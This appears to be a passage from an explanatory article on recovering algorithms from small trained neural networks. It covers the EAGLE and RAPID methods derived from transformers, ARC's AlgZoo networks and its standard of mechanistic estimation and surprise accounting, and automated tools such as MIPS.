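Putting these numbers back into the formula for attention gives the update that the researchers named EAGLE:

A′ = A − ηρ·AAᵀA and B′ = B − ηρ·BAᵀA

C′ = C − γρ·AAᵀC and D′ = D + γρ·BAᵀC

The constants η and γ are the same in every layer. The paper's listing of the algorithm has a minus sign in the formula for D, while its proof has a plus sign. Since D doesn't affect the other blocks, the minus sign only makes the result come out negative.

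D approaches the correct answer because the updates keep the sum D + WC constant. The first line multiplies A and B by the same matrix, so B = WA stays true. The second line therefore adds to D exactly what it takes away from WC. D starts at zero, so the sum equals the correct answer, and D reaches that answer as C shrinks to zero. With A = 2, B = 6, C = 5, γ = 1 and ρ = ¼, a single update takes C from 5 to 0 and D from 0 to 15.

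The formula also closely matches the network's internal activations. Over ten training runs, the mean squared difference between the network's activations and those of the extracted algorithm was at most 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ in any layer, or typically about 0.02 per entry. Fixing γ at 1.92η changed the predictions by a mean squared difference of 3.5 × 10⁻⁴, compared with the network's own error of about 1 × 10⁻³. EAGLE is therefore a good description of the layers' computation, but these differences are too large for it to predict the network's smaller errors.

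### Two singular values through EAGLE

Lutz and colleagues prove their convergence result for η = ⅓ and γ = 1, with ρ calculated from each matrix's own largest singular value. Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.1. The first update turns them into

1 × (1 − ⅓) = 0.667 and 0.1 × (1 − 0.01/3) = 0.0997

so the condition number falls from 10 to 6.7. In the direction of the larger value, C is already zero after this update and the answer is complete. The other direction takes longer:

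| Updates | Smaller singular value ÷ larger | Answer still missing in the weak direction | The same, if A never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 92% | 97% |
| 5 | 0.66 | 64% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.97 | 10% | 93% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.002% | 91% |

The last column shows ordinary gradient descent, which would need about 1,060 steps to get as far as EAGLE does in nine. EAGLE's early updates mostly bring the singular values closer together, which makes the problem easier, and it then finishes very quickly. The theorem shows that, in general, the number of updates grows with the logarithm of the condition number, and that once the singular values are close together, each update roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

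The trained network uses different constants, with η about 1 and γ about 1.9. Its weights are fixed after training, so they can't adapt to each matrix. They fit the largest singular value in a typical batch of training matrices, and most matrices have a smaller maximum than that. For a matrix with singular values at 0.6 and 0.06 of the batch maximum, the update gives 0.384 and 0.0598, and the condition number falls from 10 to 6.4. If ρ came from each matrix's own largest singular value instead, the first update with η = 1 would turn that value into 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

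These constants also imply that the method fails when a singular value is more than about 3 per cent above the assumed maximum, because the update then makes C grow in that direction instead of shrinking. The training loss did jump occasionally, typically when a matrix had an unusually large singular value. The standalone program avoids this by estimating ‖A‖ separately for each matrix, a step the researchers added.

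At a condition number of 10,000, EAGLE took about 100 times fewer steps than conjugate gradient, a standard method for solving linear equations. But this saves little or no computation, because each EAGLE step multiplies whole matrices together. For the 240×240 matrices in these tests, that takes a hundred or more times as many operations as a conjugate gradient step. Direct methods solve the same problem in about as many operations as a few EAGLE steps.

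EAGLE looks more useful when several machines each hold part of the data. In a network with one attention head per machine, the weights showed that each machine passed on only its changes to C and D, although the architecture allowed it to share everything. Gradient descent sends the same amount of data per round but needed 10 to 100 times as many rounds. The advantage depends on an index of how well the machines' data cover the space. The paper's formula gives an index of 1 when every machine covers all directions, and 1/M when M machines divide the directions between them. The paper's text describes the second case as ideal, which contradicts the formula.

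In a third version, the researchers limited the query and key tables to rank 5, so each layer could compare the data along only five directions. The near-diagonal blocks then looked like random projections, which are used in sketching, a known way to save computation. The two blocks in each layer were only roughly alike, with a relative difference of 0.28. They are also fixed once training ends, whereas the standalone program draws new random projections at each step.

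### How new is EAGLE?

EAGLE is a good example of how hard it is to judge novelty from a formula's appearance. When D is a single number, its update is the same as GD++, as Lutz and colleagues acknowledge. The part that changes A is also old. With η = ⅓, and with A rescaled after each update so that its largest singular value is 1, every singular value follows the rule

s′ = (3s − s³)/2

This is a form of the Newton–Schulz iteration, which goes back to a 1933 paper on inverting matrices. This form pushes all singular values towards 1 and doesn't itself produce an inverse. Vladymyrov and others had already shown in 2024 that a suitable version of GD++ converges similarly fast.

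The EAGLE paper nevertheless rejects the description of the method as gradient descent, a description that Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had also used in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*. Its first reason is that gradient descent adjusts a parameter such as W, but nothing in the training indicates that W exists. Its second is that the network improves the conditioning of A continuously, instead of finishing this first and then taking gradient steps.

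The second reason is a fair description of the computation. The first is weaker, because the paper's own appendix contains a version that keeps track of W:

W′ = W − γρ(WA − B)Aᵀ

This is a gradient step on the squared error between WA and B, using the current A and B. Multiplying W by the original C gives EAGLE's D at every step, so the two versions are the same calculation written in terms of different quantities. Reducing EAGLE to its smallest special case, rescaling it, and rewriting it in terms of other quantities each lead to an older, related method. An investigator checking whether a recovered formula is new should therefore try all three before searching the literature.

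EAGLE is best seen as a variant of known methods. Its contribution is showing that networks trained under three different restrictions learn nearly the same update, and analysing how that update behaves when the data are spread over several machines.

### Random shuffles that make weights readable

Linear attention made the weights in EAGLE unusually easy to interpret. Most transformers instead use softmax to convert attention scores into shares. In *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (April 2026), Lutz, Haris and colleagues trained softmax transformers to sort points into three classes from 64 labelled examples, each with seven features. The products of the weight matrices showed little visible structure.

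One reason is that the network can store its features in any arrangement, and can use a different one in each layer. The task itself doesn't depend on the order of the features, and renaming the classes only renames the answer. The researchers used this to constrain the network. During training, they shuffled the features and the class labels before each attention layer and reversed the shuffle on the layer's output:

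Z′ = Z + Attn(ZP)·Pᵀ

Z holds the activations and P is the shuffle. A fixed shuffle would have no effect, because the weights could adapt to it. The researchers therefore drew a new shuffle for every layer and every input, so that the weights had to work for all of them.

This greatly restricts the weights. If a table treats every shuffle alike, the entry that connects features 1 and 2 must equal the one that connects features 5 and 7, because some shuffle turns the first pair into the second. The same argument applies to the other entries, so a table with 10 rows and 10 columns has only six different values instead of 100: two for features with features, two for labels with labels, and one for each of the two mixed blocks. Training doesn't enforce this exactly, but the trained weights came close.

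A neat diagonal pattern is therefore partly a result of the method. Training still determined the six values. The mixed blocks and the off-diagonal feature entries came out near zero, and the remaining label entries subtracted the average over the classes. That left two numbers per table, or four per layer, here called a, b, u and v:

S = softmax(a·XXᵀ + b·YYᵀ)

X′ = X + u·SX and Y′ = Y + v·SY

X holds the features of the examples and Y their labels, after subtracting the class average. Each example moves in the direction of an average of the others, with more weight on those that have similar features or the same label. The query starts without a label, so at first its weights depend only on features. If it attends mostly to red examples, it picks up some of the red label, so it attends to red examples even more in the next layer. The procedure resembles mean-shift, an established clustering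 method that repeatedly moves points towards local averages, but it also uses labels.

### Do the shuffles reveal an algorithm or create one?

The readable weights belong to a second network, trained with a constraint that the first didn't have. Lutz and colleagues argue that both run the same algorithm because they behave alike. After averaging over five training runs, the two kinds of network gave the correct class nearly the same probabilities on 10,000 tasks, with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.98. They also responded similarly to small changes in the query, with a correlation above 0.95, and relied on similar examples, with a correlation of about 0.8. Two unconstrained networks resembled each other about as much as an unconstrained network resembled a constrained one. The formula with four numbers per layer agreed less well with the unconstrained network, at an R² of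 about 0.9.

This is good evidence that the shuffles did not much change what the network computes. It is weaker evidence about how the network computes it, because the comparisons cover only the outputs and how they respond to the inputs. Averaging over training runs could also hide differences between individual networks. A better test would be to check, layer by layer, whether a change of coordinates turns the unconstrained network's activations into the ones the formula predicts.

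The researchers also found the same weight pattern after retraining on other tasks, including one in which 30 per cent of the labels were wrong. This repetition is less surprising because the shuffles allow few other patterns. More convincingly, they expected from the formula that unlabelled examples would help, because these show where the clusters are. With eight labelled examples, adding up to 120 unlabelled ones raised a transformer's accuracy from about 75 to over 80 per cent.

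In the classification network, the researchers could stop shuffling after training because the learned weights worked the same way without it. The network behind RAPID still needs its random transformations after training because they became part of the procedure.

### The network behind RAPID

After the classification study, Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner*, trained softmax transformers to solve systems of linear equations. Each input contains 15 equations in 15 unknowns, written Xw = y, and a query q. The network must predict q·w without being given w. At each layer, the researchers applied one random rotation that mixed the equations and another that mixed the unknowns, then rotated the layer's output back.

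In the networks with 30 layers, the products of the weight tables were again close to diagonal, and two numbers per layer were enough to summarise them. One of them, γ, scales the matching scores, and the other, α, sets the size of the update:

K = softmax(γ·UGUᵀ) and C = I + α·UᵀKU

X′ = CX and y′ = Cy

Here U is the random rotation that mixes the equations, and G = XXᵀ is the Gram matrix, which contains the dot products between the equations' coefficient vectors. When the researchers replaced the learned tables with these two numbers, the predictions matched the original network's with an R² above 0.98. The mean squared error changed by 0.0064, which is small compared with the correct answers' variance of 1.

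Each layer adds multiples of some equations to others. Because it does the same to both sides, the solution w stays the same, but the system becomes easier or harder to solve. Although the training rewarded only the final prediction, the median condition number of G fell from about 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. It sometimes rose again, especially near the last layers.

Layers usually lowered the condition number when α and γ had opposite signs and |α| < 1. About 80 per cent of layers met both conditions, and the median such layer lowered the condition number for 95.5 per cent of test systems. The limit on α guarantees that the update can be reversed, so no information about the solution is lost.

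An example with two equations shows why it helps for γ and α to have opposite signs. Suppose each equation has a product of 1 with itself and −0.8 with the other. The eigenvalues of G, which are the squared singular values of X, are then 1.8 and 0.2, so its condition number is 9. With a negative γ, softmax gives the smallest products the largest weights, so each equation gives the most weight to the other one. If α is positive, the layer adds part of that other equation. Adding 0.3 of each equation to the other changes the eigenvalues to 0.882 and 0.338, which lowers the condition number to 2.6. If the product had been +0.8, the same step would have raised the condition number from 9 to 31. The rotations help because they keep changing which products are negative.

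### What training supplied and what the researchers designed

RAPID is a preconditioner, which means that it turns a system of equations into an equivalent one that other methods can solve faster. It works on any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive, and it needs neither example answers nor a query. Getting from the network to this program took several design decisions:

| Part | Trained network | RAPID |
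|---|---|---|
| Mixing | The researchers insert random rotations at every layer | The researchers substitute random sign changes and a fast fixed transform |
| Which rows to add | Softmax spreads the weight over all rows, and training sets γ | Each row adds only the one with which it has the smallest product |
| A row's product with itself | Counts like any other | Never counts |
| Step size | Training sets α, mostly close to 1 | A formula sets it, at no more than about 0.1 for 1,024 rows |

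Training therefore produced the near-diagonal weights, the combination of signs and the use of such layers to improve conditioning, while softmax came from the architecture. The rotations are the hardest part to classify. Nothing in the usual treatment of examples would lead a network to replace them with random mixtures, and the rotations don't cancel out, because softmax gives different results before and after mixing. All the networks that Lutz and colleagues report had rotations during training, so their experiments don't show whether an ordinary transformer would learn to improve conditioning in the same way.

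### Tests on real matrices, and a proof for a slower version

The researchers tested RAPID on 31 matrices from SuiteSparse, a public collection that includes many problems from structural engineering. They chose them by size and condition number, without looking at how RAPID performed. After the usual rescaling of the diagonal, RAPID lowered the condition number of all 31 at every number of steps they tried, from 10 to 500. These are the averages:

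| RAPID steps | Condition number | Conjugate gradient iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94,992 | 266 |
| 10 | 82,688 | 251 |
| 100 | 35,443 | 145 |
| 500 | 4,600 | 41 |

The matrices, with up to 6,000 rows, are much larger than the network's 15 equations, so the idea works outside the setting in which it arose. On four families of artificial matrices, 500 steps reduced the condition number from about 10,000 to between 5 and 6. Ten steps did not always reduce it, and in one family the average rose slightly.

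It is less clear whether RAPID saves time. A hundred steps save about 121 iterations of conjugate gradient, but each step takes more computation than an iteration. RAPID makes most sense for solving many systems with the same matrix, because the result can be reused. Many of the test matrices also consist mostly of zeros. Ordinary solvers use these zeros to save work, but RAPID's mixing fills them in. The researchers didn't compare running times, and the only other preconditioner in their main comparison was a randomised one that works best when a few eigenvalues dominate.

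They do prove that a modified version reaches any fixed condition number. For d rows and an initial condition number κ, the expected number of steps grows no faster than d·log d·log κ. The proof requires completely random rotations and lets each row choose only from a small block of other rows. Random rotations make little practical difference, as the faster mixing gave condition numbers within 0.5 per cent of theirs after 100 steps. Restricting the choice of rows slows the method considerably. With blocks of eight rows, 500 steps lowered the condition number by 27 to 55 per cent, compared with about 99 per cent for the practical version.

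The practical version has no such guarantee. For some matrices, a single round of the fast mixing produces a diagonal matrix, which leaves RAPID nothing useful to choose from. Fresh random signs at each step make this unlikely to keep happening, but nobody has proved that they always prevent it.

### RAPID's older relatives

The researchers describe RAPID's central step as new. They compared the network's errors with those of gradient descent and conjugate gradient. Errors from separately trained networks correlated at about 0.8 with one another, but below 0.5 with those of either method. However, the researchers did not make the same comparison with GD++ or EAGLE, which are much closer to RAPID.

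The connection appears when softmax is taken out of the formula. The rotations then cancel, C becomes I + αγG, and the update is

X′ = X + αγ·XXᵀX

This is EAGLE's update for A. When α and γ have opposite signs, the update has the minus sign that makes large singular values shrink faster than small ones. So the sign rule is probably the softmax version of a behavior already known in linear transformers.

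Softmax matters because it turns a smooth change to the whole matrix into corrections between particular rows, and RAPID builds on this effect. Carl Jacobi's 1846 method for finding eigenvalues also works through a matrix one off-diagonal entry at a time, but its rotations preserve the eigenvalues, while RAPID's additions bring them closer together. RAPID as a whole may well be new, but its random mixing and its rule for choosing rows came from the researchers.

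## Small networks that resist full explanation, 2026

EAGLE and RAPID were possible because a few numbers per layer could replace whole tables of weights. A network with very few weights doesn't necessarily simplify like that. AlgZoo, the collection that contains M2,2, has recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less understand has 32 parameters. They also put a lot of work into one with 432 but failed to understand it. They released the collection partly to argue that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones.

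### What ARC counts as an explanation

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate, which is a prediction of the network's accuracy or loss deduced from its weights. For a network that picks one of ten positions, 10 per cent counts as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, but a very poor one.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows how strictly the group uses the word "deduced". Suppose a rough analysis of a program with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, and someone then runs it on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Treating these inputs as a sample would give an average of about 1. A mechanistic estimate has to be 100/2ⁿ, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like the hundred.

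Knowing the network's structure can more than offset this disadvantage. Suppose a network's output is dangerous only if three conditions hold, and its weights show that the conditions are independent. If each holds once in a million cases, all three hold together once in 10¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs, while observing a dangerous output would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

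One way ARC judges an estimate is to compare its error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network has accuracy p, an estimate from N random inputs has an average squared error of p(1 − p)/N. At an accuracy of 95.3 per cent, 100 inputs typically give an error of about 2.1 percentage points, and 10,000 give about 0.2. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies of the network.

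### Counting surprise in bits

The other test is surprise accounting, which ARC introduced in 2024:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

A check that could have gone either way counts as one bit, and finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) counts as 11 bits. The first term penalises explanations that rely on many coincidences, and the second penalises those that leave the result unexplained.

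ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It looks random, but its output is TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. The total falls as the explanation improves:

| What the explanation points out | Its own cost | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
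| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last observation shows that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always TRUE. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than that, so the pattern is hardly progress on its own, but it is necessary for the full explanation.

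For M2,2, ARC counts about 40 bits. The signs of the ten weights take 10 bits, and checking whether each of the four hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 takes 4. Comparing the two coefficients in the wedges where one neuron is active takes another 4, and the near-equality in the two wedges where both are active takes 22. The comparisons in the single-neuron wedges follow from the checks on the hidden weights, so about 36 bits should be enough.

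A network counts as fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select it, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no choices that training had to get right. The bits of optimization are hard to count. The size of the weights gives an upper limit, which is 320 bits for M2,2 at 32 bits per weight. ARC says only that 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. Deciding whether even the smallest network is fully understood therefore still takes some judgement.

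### Thirty-two parameters

M4,3 has four neurons and finds the second largest of three numbers with 98.5 per cent accuracy. It already has too many linear pieces for a complete list of them to be a good explanation. ARC's researchers instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to deal with several pieces at once.

The second largest of three numbers is also the second smallest, so reversing all three signs doesn't change which position is correct. If a network had the same symmetry, an investigator would have to check only half of its pieces. But the symmetries of a trained network are never exact, so a good estimate has to allow for the mismatch.

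Notes by Jacob Hilton, linked from ARC's post, give two estimates of the accuracy of M4,3, each using different symmetries and a different amount of computation. The researchers found that they could roughly match the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand the network, but they are less sure than they are for M2,2. The analysis also led to a hand-built replica that is 99.99 per cent accurate and makes about 150 times fewer mistakes than the trained network.

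### A running maximum inside M16,10

The 432-parameter network, M16,10, has 16 neurons and finds the second largest of ten numbers 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers could not go through its linear pieces one by one, so they looked for groups of neurons that do a recognisable calculation on their own.

After rescaling, they noticed that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. If we round their weights to whole numbers, each new input x changes their activations as follows:

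n₂′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

n₄′ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum of these two activations is always the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. Call this running maximum M. The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that each step preserves it. At the start n₂, n₄ and M are all 0. Now suppose that n₂ + n₄ = M before some step. M is never negative, so ReLU leaves it alone and n₂′ = M. The identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b gives

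n₄′ = ReLU(x − M) = max(x, M) − M

Adding the two gives n₂′ + n₄′ = max(x, M), the new running maximum. Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum from one step earlier, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest input raised it.

### Maxima that leave one number out

Three more neurons take their input from this pair:

n₇′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

n₆′ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

n₁′ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

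By the same identity, n₇′ is the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest number. Neuron 6 uses only n₂, which is one step behind, so it computes the same difference but leaves the number just before the latest out of the maximum. Neuron 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest. This works because n₆ − n₇ is the difference between a maximum that leaves out one number and the full maximum, and adding n₂ + n₄ cancels the full maximum.

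The sequence 2, 7, 5, 4 shows all five neurons at work:

| New input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum of 2 and 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 1 computes 7 + 0 + 0 − 2 − 4 = 1. Adding the latest input, 4, to the activations of neurons 7, 6 and 1 gives 7, 7 and 5. These are, in order, the maximum of all four numbers, the maximum without the 5 and the maximum without the 7. Neuron 1 gives the second largest number only at this step, because when the next number arrives it will leave out the 5 instead of the 7.

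ARC's researchers extended the idea to all ten positions. Their hand-built replica uses 22 neurons to compute ten maxima, each leaving out a different number, and is 99 per cent accurate.

These ten values show where the largest number is, since the maximum drops only when that number is left out. They also give the size of the second largest number, but not its position, which the network has to report. For example, the sequences 2, 7, 5, 4 and 5, 7, 2, 4 both produce the values 7, 5, 7, 7, but the 5 is in a different place in each. A network therefore also needs some record of the order in which the numbers arrived.

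The formulas also treat 0 as one of the inputs, so they can't measure the second largest number when it is negative. This happens when at most one of the ten numbers is positive. For numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, the chance of this is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1 per cent, which is close to the replica's error rate. If these sequences cause most of its mistakes, this calculation is a mechanistic estimate of the replica's accuracy.

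### What the features leave out

The same calculation cannot account for the trained network, which is wrong 4.7 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers had used the fact that five of its neurons have only a few strong connections. Most of the other eleven are densely connected. The researchers could not match most of the network's neurons to those of the replica, which has six more.

Rounding the weights also introduces errors. Suppose the weights that carry the maximum forward were 1.02 instead of 1. If the first number were the maximum, its stored value would be about 20 per cent too large by the end of the sequence, enough to put two close numbers in the wrong order. ARC's derivation does not account for such errors, which matter more for neurons that depend on several others. In M2,2, the tiny mismatch between two coefficients predicted the error rate.

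### Two readers take up the problem

Two readers published their own analyses of M16,10 in the comments on ARC's post. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, and found a formula for what each of these receives from the network's memory before the new input is added:

a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0)

M and S are the largest and second largest numbers so far, and δ is the number of steps since the largest one arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b for each value of δ. The formula has an R² of 0.992, although this falls to about 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

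The reader's formula agrees well with the leave-one-out maxima. Neuron 6, for example, receives n₂, the maximum from one step earlier. If the largest number has only just arrived, n₂ is the second largest, or 0 if that is negative. Otherwise n₂ is the largest. In the idealised network, a and b would therefore switch between 0 and 1 as δ changes. The formula extends this pattern to neuron 8 and allows for weights that aren't whole numbers. But the reader fitted the coefficients to recorded activations, and only partly understood how the weights produce them. He or she had not examined ten of the neurons, and did not know how the network tracks the second largest number's position.

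The other reader made progress on that question by setting all but the two largest numbers to zero, which raised the network's accuracy to 100 per cent. The eight smaller numbers must therefore cause the mistakes by disturbing a calculation that works without them.

On these simpler inputs, the list of 16 activations moves along a spiral from step to step, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. If each step turned the activations by 36 degrees, for example, a number that arrived four steps before the end would produce a turn of 144 degrees. Other networks use similar circles for addition and for counting characters, but here the turning happens over time.

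The network must then distinguish the second-largest number from the largest, but the final activations are almost the same when the two swap places. A correction about a quarter of the size of the main spiral separates the two cases. It lowers the logit for the largest number's position, raises the logit for the second largest's, and changes sign when the two numbers swap places.

Later, the reader recorded which neurons are active at each step. With that pattern fixed, all the steps after the second number can be multiplied together into a single matrix. These matrices differ a lot between the two orders:

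| | Largest number first | Second largest first |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue | 0.76 to 1.05 | 1.37 to 2.91 |
| Share of the variation in the logits that a few directions explain | 94 to 98% with three | 87 to 93% with one |

A group of neurons called comparators may explain part of the difference. When the largest number comes first, each distance between the two numbers switches off a different combination of comparators, but when it comes second, its arrival switches all of them off.

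### Why these analyses don't pass the test

Hilton, who works at ARC, replied that the second reader seemed to be getting close and asked whether the argument could become a mechanistic estimate. That would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

An estimate based only on the simplified inputs would put the network's accuracy at 100 per cent, which is 4.7 percentage points too high. Running the network on 20 ordinary sequences typically gives an error of the same size, and takes fewer than 60,000 multiplications, which a laptop can do almost instantly. An explanation has to include the effects of the eight smaller numbers to give a more accurate estimate than this sample does.

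The matrices are more mechanistic because they come from the weights. But the reader needs to know in advance which neurons will be active, and has a separate matrix for each of the 90 ways to place the two numbers. With ten nonzero inputs there would be far more cases. The reader called the description in an earlier version long and said it involved "a fair amount of hand waving".

In a later comment, Hilton could not recall any specific work on these networks in the previous six months apart from the two readers' analyses. He called their progress "fairly marginal" and thought the challenge was not much closer to a solution.

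### Why 432 parameters are hard to explain

Sixteen ReLU neurons running for ten steps have 160 on/off states, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations. Most can never occur, but the linear pieces still multiply with every step, and a list of checks needs at least one bit per piece. The 432 weights take up about 13,800 bits at 32 bits each, so a list longer than that would be a worse explanation than the weights themselves.

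Researchers can often avoid such a list by finding a small part of the network that accounts for most of its performance, as they did for arithmetic in Llama3-8B. M16,10 has no obvious part like this. The second reader found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy, so an investigator can't explain the network by studying only a few of them.

The approximations would be even harder to handle in a formal proof, which, like the proofs by Wu and colleagues, must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. ARC allows estimates that treat whatever remains unexplained as random until someone points out a pattern. Mathematicians reason this way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, although nobody has proved it. For M16,10, one could treat the small leftover weights as noise and estimate how often they change the answer. But training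 adjusted all the weights together, so the leftover weights may well contain patterns that matter.

ARC's researchers expect that a solution would have to combine features such as the leave-one-out maxima with the symmetry-based counting they used on M4,3, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis.

### Estimates that do beat sampling

Researchers have had more success with untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, published in May 2026, covers random-weight multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain stacks of layers. The method summarises each layer's activations by their averages, variances, correlations and similar higher-order quantities. It calculates each layer's summary from the previous one, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes as accurate as sampling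 while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It was often slower in practice because the researchers had not tried to optimise it for their hardware.

This works because the activations of a wide random network roughly follow a bell curve, so a short summary of their distribution leaves little out. Training can make particular higher-order correlations important, and the method would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to supply this as advice that a second algorithm updates after every training step.

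M16,10 is also narrow, trained and recurrent, and all three features make estimation hard. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the May result, lists very deep networks, narrow networks and trained networks as open problems. ARC also expects recurrent networks to be much harder than MLPs, even with random weights, because they reuse the same weights at every step.

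ARC's White-Box Estimation Challenge, launched in 2026, also uses random networks. Hilton explained that trained networks would be awkward for a contest because entrants could spend a lot of computing time beforehand fitting a statistical formula that predicts a network's average output from its weights. Mechanistic methods would struggle to beat such a formula, which could win without explaining how the network works.

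### Is this standard too strict?

One objection is that people can understand a procedure without being able to calculate how often it fails. The accuracy of M16,10 is an average over every possible sequence of ten random numbers. Such an average can be hard to work out even for a programmer who understands every line of a program, and most programmers would instead run the program many times. On this view, the two readers have learned a good deal about the algorithm, and they lack an accurate estimate mainly because the calculation is hard.

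The standard doesn't require people to understand the explanation. ARC expects that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, but it would still meet the standard if an algorithm could use it to make good estimates. The AlgZoo post acknowledges that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this.

ARC replies that it wants explanations in order to predict rare and dangerous behaviour. Sampling is almost useless for estimating a probability far below one divided by the number of samples. On random networks, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than this limit with an error below 30 per cent, using about as much computation as sampling. An explanation that covers only a network's typical behaviour would not help with such estimates. Comparing methods with sampling also gives researchers a target that doesn't depend on whether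 anyone feels they understand the network. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that this comparison could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

This is a good reason to hold safety tools to the standard, but a less strict test would be enough to decide whether someone has recovered an algorithm. For example, researchers could use the spiral account to predict which sequences M16,10 gets wrong and which position it chooses instead. If those predictions were right much more often than chance, the account would be substantially correct, even if deriving the model's overall accuracy from it took more computation than sampling.

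It is also uncertain whether good explanations of trained networks can be found with reasonable effort. In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), the group's executive director thinks they very likely exist, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a calculation, but puts the odds below 50-50 that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place. Training a network as small as M16,10 takes very little computation, so if the optimistic view is right, finding its explanation should take little computation too. But that view concerns automated search, and the analyses of M16,10 so far have relied mostly on people reading weights and activations, so their failure is only weak evidence against it.

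## Automated recovery and its checks, 2023–2026

Programs can already do parts of the analysis that ARC hopes to automate. They simplify trained weights, fit formulas to activations, suggest what a component does and run experiments on it. Deciding whether an explanation is right has been harder to automate.

### Networks generated to be readable

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) used one in *Generating Interpretable Networks using Hypernetworks* to generate networks that add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. They rewarded the hypernetwork for simple weights as well as accurate answers, hoping to get readable networks without choosing the algorithm in advance.

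They expected only one algorithm, which uses |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and needs two neurons for each number. Some of the generated networks did use it, but another, which the researchers named the pudding algorithm, was more common:

|x₁| + … + |x₁₆| = 2·(ReLU(−x₁) + … + ReLU(−x₁₆)) + (x₁ + … + x₁₆)

For the numbers 3, −5 and 1, the plain sum is −1 and the negative number contributes 2 × 5, so the total is 9. This method uses one neuron for each number and one more for the sum, so 16 numbers need 17 neurons instead of 32. Still other networks added up the outputs of many neurons with random weights. Each neuron's output curves upwards in its own direction, and together they roughly imitate the bowl shape of the correct function.

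The pudding algorithm surprised the researchers, but it is closely related to the one they expected. The identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which also explained M2,2, converts one formula into the other.

People still had to recognise these algorithms by looking at drawings that place strongly connected neurons close together. When Liao and colleagues trained the same kind of network in the ordinary way, it was more accurate, but its weights showed no clear pattern. They hypothesise that it runs a messier version of the pudding algorithm, with several neurons for some inputs. A hypernetwork can therefore supply candidate algorithms for an ordinary network, but each candidate needs testing on that network.

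### From a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole route from training a network to writing a program. Their system, MIPS, handles recurrent networks that process lists of bits or integers:

1. Search for the smallest network that learns the task without mistakes.
2. Change the coordinates of its memory to simplify the weights, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
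3. Record the memory at every step, group the recorded states into clusters, and assign bits or integers to each cluster.
4. Search for the simplest formulas that give the next state and the output, and insert them into a Python template.

The third step often relies on even spacing. If a network's memory is a single number that takes only the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. The network is therefore storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5, each multiplied by 1.5 with 0.2 added.

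The second step makes the program much more readable. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS without this step produced a program whose variables start at values such as 198, −11 and 483 and mix at every step. With it, the program stores the last five numbers and adds them.

MIPS produced a fully accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to write programs from examples, solved 30 but missed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so the score measures how often MIPS can extract an algorithm from a working network.

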